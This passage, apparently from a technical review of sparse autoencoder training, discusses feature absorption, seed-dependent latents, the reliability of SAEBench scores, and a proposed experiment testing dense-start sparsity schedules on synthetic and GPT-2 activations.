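In two further experiments, the researchers let the parent's strength vary, and then let the child occur without the parent 5% of the time. Both produced *partial absorption*, in which the parent latent is still active alongside the child latent but more weakly than it should be. The tilt model reproduces their measured activations closely, with one angle for each experiment:

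| Experiment | Parent strength | Child strength | Measured activations (parent latent, child latent) | Tilt model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent strength varies | 1.00 | 1 | 0.22, 1.27 | 0.22, 1.27 at 38° |
| | 0.90 | 1 | 0.12, 1.27 | 0.12, 1.27 |
| | 0.75 | 1 | 0, 1.26 | 0, 1.25 |
| Child sometimes alone | 1 | 1 | 0.67, 1.05 | 0.67, 1.05 at 18° |
| | 0 | 1 | 0, 0.95 | 0, 0.95 |

In the first experiment, the tilt stops before 45° because the parent latent can add more of its direction but can't subtract any. If the child latent supplied the parent's full average strength, it would supply too much whenever the parent was weak.

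In the second, a tilted child latent adds an unwanted piece of the parent direction whenever the child occurs alone. The resulting error grows with the square of the tilt, while the saving in L1 cost is roughly proportional to the tilt itself. A small tilt therefore always pays. If the parent accompanies the child 95% of the time, the best tilt for small λ is about 9.5λ radians, or roughly 5° at λ = 0.01. This is a single stable angle that depends on the final λ, so different ramps should all end there if training converges. (A tilt of 18° would need a λ of about 0.04, far more than the 0.00003 listed for the toy setup. The model explains the pattern of activations better than the size of the tilt.)

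Absorption can be much faster when the child feature is stronger than the parent. If the child is h times as strong, absorption is complete when tan θ = 1/h, and the pull towards it is h times as strong. The "short" latent, with about a fifth of the similarity to the probe and five times the activation, fits h = 5. At h = 5, absorption is complete at a tilt of only 11°, and plain gradient descent gets there about 25 times sooner than with equal strengths. A ramp may therefore need to be much longer to protect a strong child feature than a weak one.

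Tying the encoder weights to the decoder weights blocks the path to absorption, because the parent latent's encoder can no longer move away from its decoder direction. If the child latent tilts towards the parent by an angle θ, it also becomes active on inputs with only the parent. The error rises by sin²θ on those inputs and by 2 sin²θ on child inputs, and the L1 penalty rises too. Toy SAEs with tied weights recover both features under an L1 penalty. However, absorption is still possible with tied weights under TopK with k = 1. A latent that points halfway between the two feature directions scores 1.41 on inputs with both features (p + c) and 0.71 on inputs with only the parent (p), while the parent latent scores 1 on both. TopK therefore selects a latent that reconstructs each input exactly.

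### Features with several dimensions

Some features need more than one direction. The days of the week, for example, lie on a ring in Mistral-7B. Dalili and Mahdavi study what an L1 penalty does to a dictionary that already represents such a feature with as few directions as possible.

Suppose a two-dimensional feature has latents along (1, 0) and (0, 1), plus a spare latent that duplicates the first. Reconstructing the input (1, 1) requires a code with an L1 norm of 2. If the spare latent turns to 45°, the norm falls to 1.41, exactly the same reduction that absorption brings. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that even the smallest turn in this direction lowers the average loss, provided that λ is not too large and the codes are optimal. The original dictionary is therefore not a local minimum, so even if a dense phase found it, a later L1 penalty would split the feature across more latents than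 it needs.

Their theorem doesn't cover TopK, but they report an experiment on synthetic data that varies the number of active latents (L0). For features with 16 dimensions, reducing L0 from 64 to 32 raised the number of latents that account for most of a feature's reconstruction from about 32 to 647. For features with four dimensions, that number stayed near 8. As with absorption under TopK, the problem appeared when L0 became too small for the feature.

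### At what penalty do children merge into their parent?

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, use the word absorption for a different problem, in which a dictionary represents a whole family of features by their shared direction. An example is a single latent for fruit in place of separate latents for apple, banana and pear. In their model, each child direction is the shared direction plus a part of its own with length α. Suppose n children are present and the penalty is λ per active latent. Separate latents cost nλ and leave no error. A single parent latent costs λ and leaves an error of α²n. The parent alone is cheaper when

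λ ≥ α²n/(n − 1)

The threshold is 0.375 when α = 0.5 and three children are present, but there is no threshold when only one child is present, because the parent latent then saves nothing. A token contains only one word like "short", so the formula doesn't predict when "short" absorbs "starts with S".

Zhang and colleagues compared the two losses on synthetic data and found that the switch occurred within 15% of the predicted penalty in all 30 settings. This test mostly confirms the algebra, because it didn't involve training. When they trained TopK SAEs in 16 settings, 12 switched within one step of the predicted sparsity budget.

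Their evidence from a language model is less direct. A preregistered test on Pythia-160m gave a correlation of +0.41, whereas support for the theory required −0.6 or lower. They then developed another measure, which compares how well the dictionary matches parent and child directions. On held-out word families, it gave correlations of −0.61 and −0.91 in two layers. These results support some link between the theory and real dictionaries, but the researchers chose this measure after the first one had failed.

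The threshold is a penalty strength, so a ramp that starts below it and ends above it must cross it during training. From then on, the single parent latent gives the lower loss, regardless of where the ramp started.

### Could a schedule still help?

A schedule could reduce absorption if training stopped before the child latent's decoder direction had fully tilted toward the parent's. Another option is to freeze the decoder after the dense phase and train only the encoder at the final sparsity. If the frozen directions were correct, the child latent's direction could not shift to include the parent's. A low k might still exclude the parent latent from some inputs, but the missing direction would then appear as reconstruction error instead of being absorbed into another latent.

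Freezing also preserves any mistakes from the dense phase. With no penalty, or with a high k, the absorbed and correct dictionaries reconstruct equally well, so something other than reconstruction would have to lead training to the right directions. Plascencia's SAEs show that a dense solution can be far from the true features.

Matryoshka SAEs, which Bussmann and three co-authors introduced in 2025, change the objective instead. They divide the dictionary into nested parts, each containing the one before it, and add up the reconstruction errors of all the parts. Even the smallest part therefore has to reconstruct the input on its own.

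In the two-feature model, suppose the smallest part contains the parent latent and only the full dictionary contains the child latent. If the parent latent's activation on p + c falls to 1 − tan θ, the error of the smallest part rises by tan²θ. This extra error opposes the tilt, so with λ = 0.1 the tilt stops at about 3° instead of continuing to 45°. The effect lasts until the end of training, unlike that of a dense start.

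But the extra loss can cause feature mixing. When only the parent latent is available, it can reduce the error on p + c by tilting towards the child. If the child is present on a fifth of the parent's inputs, the best tilt is about 7°, ignoring the L1 penalty. The nested objective also gives no such protection if the parent and child latents are in the same part of the dictionary.

Measurements on language models are mixed. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) credits Matryoshka SAEs with partly addressing absorption. Dalili and Mahdavi compared Matryoshka SAEs with TopK and BatchTopK on GPT-2 Small, using three seeds for each type. On concept families such as months and colours, average absorption was 46% for Matryoshka, 53% for TopK and 55% for BatchTopK, but the TopK figure varied by 18 percentage points between seeds. On first letters, BatchTopK had the lowest rate of full absorption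 of the three.

Two other designs change the model more radically. In a Tree SAE, a child latent can be active only when its assigned parent latent is active. This rules out the gap that Chanin and colleagues found, at least for pairs that the tree has matched correctly. Cao and colleagues report that Tree SAEs equal or beat the best earlier SAEs on absorption. Dalili and Mahdavi replace single latents with groups of six that switch on and off together, which reduced full absorption on first letters from 21.4% to 8.7%. Reconstruction was slightly worse, at 98.7% compared with 99.7% for BatchTopK.

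Chanin and colleagues measured absorption in finished SAEs, so their results don't show when it appears during training. An experimenter could find out by training SAEs with a constant λ, a short ramp and a full-length ramp, saving checkpoints at regular intervals, and measuring the absorption rate of each. Every run should then continue at the same final λ, with the learning rate raised again and L0 matched. The tilt model predicts that frequent and strong child features will absorb their parents first, and that the three absorption rates will converge as training continues. If the full-length ramp still had a lower rate after much more training, real SAEs would have some barrier to absorption that the two-feature model lacks.

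## What do comparisons on real activations show, and how large is the noise?

Toy models give clear predictions about schedules, but we need runs on real activations to measure how much a schedule matters in practice. Of the schedules described so far, only the one in *SoftSAE* seems to have published measurements of runs without it, and they cover reconstruction but not features. To judge such measurements, we also need to know how much SAEs vary from seed to seed.

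### What happens without the annealing

*SoftSAE* trains its autoencoder on CLIP activations for 40,000 steps. It anneals the target k over 1,600 steps, or 4% of the run, and the sharpness of the selection over 1,000. For the last 6,000 steps, it selects latents with an ordinary hard cutoff.

They plot how much reconstruction quality drops without annealing and call the drop minor, but give no values. Their SAEs had an explained variance (the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures) of 0.906 with 104 active latents and 0.935 with 149. In that range, five more active latents add about 0.003, so a slight difference in final L0 (the number of active latents) could produce a minor drop by itself.

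The drop is consistent, which suggests that it isn't just noise. Reconstruction also varies little between seeds. On Gemma-2-2B, for example, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reports a standard deviation of 0.001 in explained variance across three BatchTopK SAEs. A real effect would be interesting because the ramp for k is so short that the SAE spends nearly the whole run at its final k.

The developers' explanation is specific to their method. They suggest that annealing brings the soft selection used in training closer to the hard selection used afterwards. An ordinary TopK SAE uses hard selection from the first step, so it has no such gap. The developers measured absorption in their finished SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, but not in SAEs trained without annealing.

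Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues (2025), in *TopK Language Models*, annealed sparsity inside a language model. They built TopK into the model itself, so that its own activations are sparse and can be interpreted without an SAE. All but the last two layers keep only the 64 largest of 1,024 or 2,048 activations. During the first 20% of the 20,000 training steps, each sparse layer outputs

α·f(x) + (1 − α)·TopK(f(x))

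where f(x) is the ordinary dense output and α falls linearly from 1 to 0. The largest activations keep their full size, while the others shrink in proportion to α. With k = 1 and α = 0.5, for example, the activations (3, 2, 1) become (3, 1, 0.5). All three stay active until α reaches zero, so L0 drops in a single step at the end of the ramp, when the surplus activations are already tiny. Under k-annealing, by contrast, L0 falls gradually and the surviving activations always count in full.

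Takahashi and colleagues report that annealing "greatly improves convergence", much as He and colleagues said of k-annealing on Llama. The published ablations from Takahashi's team vary k, the width of the model and the number of dense layers, but every run includes annealing, so the size of the benefit is unknown. The result also might not carry over to SAEs. Takahashi's team used annealing because standard training practices were developed for dense models, and a sparse language model has to learn its task and its sparse activations together. An SAE learns from the activations of a model that has already finished training.

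### Matching latents between two runs

A small example shows how the matching of latents works. Suppose two SAEs have three latents each, with decoder directions that all lie in one plane. The latents of run A point at 0°, 30° and 140°, and those of run B at 200°, 20° and 60°. Their cosine similarities are:

| | B1 (200°) | B2 (20°) | B3 (60°) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 (0°) | −0.94 | 0.94 | 0.50 |
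| A2 (30°) | −0.98 | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| A3 (140°) | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0.17 |

The Hungarian algorithm pairs the latents to maximize their total similarity. Here it pairs A1 with B2, A2 with B3 and A3 with B1, for a total of 2.31. Two of these three pairs reach the usual cutoff of 0.7, so the overlap is 67%. Pairing the most similar latents first would match A2 with B2 and leave A1 with a similarity of at most 0.50, for a total of 1.98. Pairing them by number would compare A1 with B1, which point in nearly opposite directions.

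Gerasimov and colleagues use a simpler rule that matches each latent to the most similar latent in the other run, even if two latents have the same match. In the example, A1 and A2 both match B2, and the overlap is again 67%. The two rules give different results when one run has two latents where the other has only one. If B3 pointed at 280°, the simpler rule would still find two matches, but the Hungarian algorithm would find only one. Such cases seem rare in practice, since the sets of matched latents under the two rules were about 98% the same. Paulo and Belrose also found that the choice of rule made almost no difference.

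### How much depends on the seed

Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents on Pythia-160M activations, using the same eight billion tokens in the same order and changing only the starting weights. The two SAEs shared 42% of their latents. On the larger Llama 3 8B, two SAEs with 131,072 latents shared 30%. Adding more seeds reduced the number of unmatched latents only slowly. With nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a given SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Many unmatched latents had clear meanings, so they were not simply failures of training.

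Some latents recur across runs much more reliably than others. In the main experiment of Gerasimov and colleagues, which used TopK SAEs on GPT-2, a latent had a match in another run about 75% of the time on average. But 52% of latents were stable, meaning that they had a match in at least 95% of the other runs, and 10% were unstable, with a match in at most 5%. The 75% is not directly comparable with the 42% for Pythia, because the models, dictionary sizes and matching criteria differed. A test of a schedule therefore requires measuring the overlap between seeds in the same setup.

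Seed dependence also varies with the type of SAE and with L0. These SAEs all have 16,384 latents:

| SAE type | L0 | Explained variance | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 71.6% | 2.8% |
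| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |

For TopK, a higher k gives better reconstruction but less agreement between seeds. Paulo and Belrose found the same pattern on Pythia. This pattern fits the earlier concern that a dense phase might make the final dictionary depend more on the seed. If it does, agreement between seeds should be lower for SAEs with a dense start than for SAEs trained at fixed sparsity. This would be easy to test, but nobody seems to have done so.

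HierarchicalTopK's features are more reproducible than TopK's at the same L0, but this could again be due to its different loss, which a temporary schedule wouldn't use.

Longer training removes only part of the instability. Gerasimov and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on budgets from 10 million to 10 billion tokens. The share of unstable latents fell at first, then levelled off at about 8%, while the share of stable latents kept rising slowly. Some of the disagreement between seeds therefore probably comes from separate minima rather than unfinished training, and a schedule could have a lasting effect only if such minima exist.

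The unstable latents matter less than their number suggests. They are active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and their descriptions more often mention spelling patterns, such as words that start with "Tro". Removing four times as many unstable latents as stable ones, to make up for their lower activity, still damages reconstruction much less.

Some of these latents may be different descriptions of the same thing. Gerasimov and colleagues illustrate this with 100 known features in a 32-dimensional space, where 20 of the features lie in a shared plane. TopK SAEs recovered the other 80 features under nearly every seed, but latents for the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The SAEs found the plane but divided it differently under different seeds. In GPT-2, the unstable latents of one run also span nearly the same part of activation space as those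 of another. A careful comparison of schedules would therefore also measure how well the latents of one run span those of the other.

### Good scores with random directions

Matching can also overstate how similar training has made two dictionaries. If two SAEs start from the same random weights and neither moves far from them, their latents will match whether or not they have found real features. The JumpReLU SAE in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* had an explained variance of 0.80 after 5% of its training steps and 0.82 after 10%, compared with 0.86 at the end, even though its directions barely moved early in training.

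Paulo and Belrose suspect that a shared seed inflated the matches in an earlier study, which found good matches between Gemma Scope SAEs for neighbouring layers. The developers told them that all the SAEs in that collection started from the same seed. Someone comparing schedules might use the same seed for both runs to reduce noise, but the overlap would then be misleadingly high compared with a baseline from different seeds.

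*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* also tests how well SAEs can score when parts of them stay random. The researchers trained BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 latents on Gemma-2-2B at an L0 of 160, using three seeds for each version:

| Version | Explained variance | Probing with one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 ± 0.026 | 0.720 ± 0.049 |
| Decoder kept near its random start | 0.785 | 0.659 ± 0.035 | 0.728 ± 0.038 |
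| Decoder frozen at random directions | 0.570 | 0.692 ± 0.014 | 0.554 ± 0.028 |
| Encoder frozen at random weights | 0.475 | 0.638 ± 0.013 | 0.641 ± 0.027 |

Causal editing measures whether changing a few latents can change one fact in the model's output, such as the country a city is in, without changing others. The SAE with a nearly random decoder did as well on this test as the fully trained one. The two also had similar scores, 0.88 and 0.90, on an automated test of how well a language model can describe the latents.

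"Near its random start" is a loose condition, requiring only that each direction keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value. A direction made of 0.8 times the start and 0.6 times a feature at right angles to it meets this condition and has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the feature. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to any given feature, so a latent could move this close to any one feature. The researchers argue that such an SAE can hardly learn meaningful directions, but it can learn directions that partly align with features. The fully frozen decoder is a better control, and its probing score was only 0.03 below that of the trained SAE.

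The benchmarks are of some use, since trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 probing comparisons and 20 of 30 editing comparisons across models, layers and SAE types. But if freezing every decoder direction at random lowers the scores so little, a schedule could change many features with no visible effect on the scores, so equal scores would be weak evidence that a schedule has little effect on the features.

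A synthetic test in the same paper is a more promising place to look for an effect. It has 3,200 known, equally common features in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active per input. With the correct L0 as the target, TopK recovered 99.9% of the features. BatchTopK explained about two thirds of the variance but found only three features with a cosine similarity above 0.8. This leaves room for a dense start to help, unlike in the toy transition test, where fixed sparsity already recovered everything. Starting BatchTopK at a higher L0 and lowering it to 20 during training would take little compute. Any improvement might not carry over to real activations, though, because TopK's advantage didn't. On Gemma, partly frozen SAEs were about as competitive with trained ones for TopK as for the other types.

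### Which benchmark scores can show a small difference

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* examines the noise in SAEBench more closely. Chanin evaluated the same Gemma Scope SAE five times, changing only the evaluation's random seed. From the spread s of the scores, he estimated that two SAEs evaluated once each must score at least about 3.93s apart for the difference to be reliable at the 95% level.

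| Test | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Probing with one latent, 113 datasets | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| Probing with one latent, 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Automated descriptions | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Removing a spurious correlation, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Disrupting one concept but not others, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.083 |

These thresholds cover only the noise in the evaluation, and training adds more. To measure the training noise, Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE that differed in a single setting, with three seeds each. The differences between variants were clearly larger than chance would produce on only seven of 34 scores, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On nine scores, a different variant came out best with each of the three seeds. Changing a schedule is a similarly small adjustment, so a comparison of one run with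 the change and one without it could easily favour either. This also helps explain why the narrow range of probing scores in SAEBench was so uninformative about p-annealing.

A precise score can also measure the wrong thing. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on synthetic activations with known features and checked whether benchmark scores rose with how well the SAEs matched those features. Probing did reasonably well, with rank correlations between 0.49 and 0.76 for single features that the SAE had room to represent. Scores on the test that disrupts one concept had essentially no correlation with match quality at the test's usual setting. The test that removes a spurious correlation ranked a perfect SAE, built from the true features, below 11 of the 35 trained ones.

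Even probing does not distinguish well among good SAEs. With 16 latents per probe, nearly every trained SAE detected single features with more than 99% accuracy, although average cosine similarity to the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

Overlap between seeds complements these scores because it depends on whether the network has learned anything. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents fell sharply, but automated descriptions could still score highly. High overlap doesn't prove, however, that a latent matches a real feature.

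### An experiment that would decide the matter

*SynthSAEBench* combines known features with many of the complications of a language model. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, and an average of 34 features are active on each input. The features' directions overlap, some features are far more common than others, and some tend to appear together. Two thirds of them belong to trees in which a child can appear only with its parent, so an experimenter can measure absorption directly by counting how often the parent's latent is inactive when the child is present.

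TopK is the simplest type to test because every run ends at the same L0. For L1 and JumpReLU, the benchmark's developers used a controller to adjust the penalty during training until L0 reached its target. That controller is itself a sparsity schedule and would have to be the same in every run.

A dense start takes up part of the run, so it can't match a fixed-sparsity run in both total training and time at the final k. The experiment therefore needs two fixed groups:

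| Group | Samples while k falls | Samples at the final k | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense start | 50 million | 150 million | 200 million |
| Fixed, same total | 0 | 200 million | 200 million |
| Fixed, same time at the final k | 0 | 150 million | 150 million |

All three groups should use the same peak learning rate and lower it only during the last 40 million samples, long after k has reached its target. If the dense start recovers more features than both fixed groups, it has a benefit that extra training at the final k doesn't provide. If it beats only the shorter fixed group, the dense phase helped, but training on the same number of samples at the final k would have helped at least as much.

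Every run should have its own seed. With five runs per group, there are ten pairs within each group and 25 pairs between the dense-start group and the fixed group of equal length. Some possible results, with invented numbers, are:

| Overlap, fixed with fixed | Overlap, dense with dense | Overlap, fixed with dense | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 75% | 75% | No sign that the schedule changes the features |
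| 75% | 75% | 60% | The schedule leads to different features |
| 75% | 90% | 75% | The schedule makes the features depend less on the seed |
| 75% | 60% | 65% | The schedule makes the features depend more on the seed |

The pairs are not independent, because each run appears in several of them. A simple solution is to shuffle which runs count as dense-start and recalculate the gap between the overlap within groups and the overlap between them. Ten runs can form two groups of five in 126 ways, so luck alone would give the true grouping the largest gap less than 1% of the time. With three runs per group there are only ten ways, so luck alone would produce even the clearest possible result 10% of the time. Several of the studies above used three seeds, which is too few for this test.

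If the groups differ, the next step is to retrain each finished SAE under the other recipe, with the learning rate raised again. Training the dense-start SAEs further at the final k tests whether their distinctive features were only a sign of unfinished training. For the fixed SAEs, k is raised to the high starting value and lowered again. If they then acquire the dense-start features, the schedule can produce those features even from a dictionary that had already settled. Some copies of each SAE should repeat their original recipe, to show how much further training alone changes them.

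An experiment by Gerasimov and colleagues suggests that a starting dictionary can persist through at least some retraining. They collected latents that reappeared across many seeds, used them to initialize new SAEs, and trained these on about two million tokens. The new SAEs reconstructed activations almost as well as ordinary ones and had far fewer unstable latents, although some latents drifted towards less reproducible directions. But two million tokens is only 0.2% of a normal run in that study, so much longer retraining might have undone the improvement.

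One dense-start schedule could begin at twice the final k, as in the toy transition test, and another at k = 768, where random axes are enough for perfect reconstruction. The final values of k should include one near the best for recovery and one well below it, since the toy results predict mixed features at a low k with any schedule. The benchmark's recommended SAE has only 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of features, so a few runs with 16,384 would show whether an effect depends on having fewer latents than features. Repeating the runs without an auxiliary loss would test whether a dense start can replace that loss.

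The basic version would take up to about 12 hours on a single H100 GPU. Training one SAE on *SynthSAEBench* takes 15 to 20 minutes, so the 15 initial runs would take up to five hours and the 20 retraining runs up to another seven.

A synthetic result would still need confirmation on a language model, because the benchmark's features are linear directions by design. For GPT-2, the 96 TopK SAEs from Gerasimov and colleagues could serve as the fixed-k group if k stayed at 64 throughout their training. Researchers would then only need to train the dense-start runs, using the same data and settings. About 8,500 latents in a given SAE reappear under nearly every seed. The existing runs show how many of these are lost when only the seed changes, which gives a baseline for the dense-start runs.
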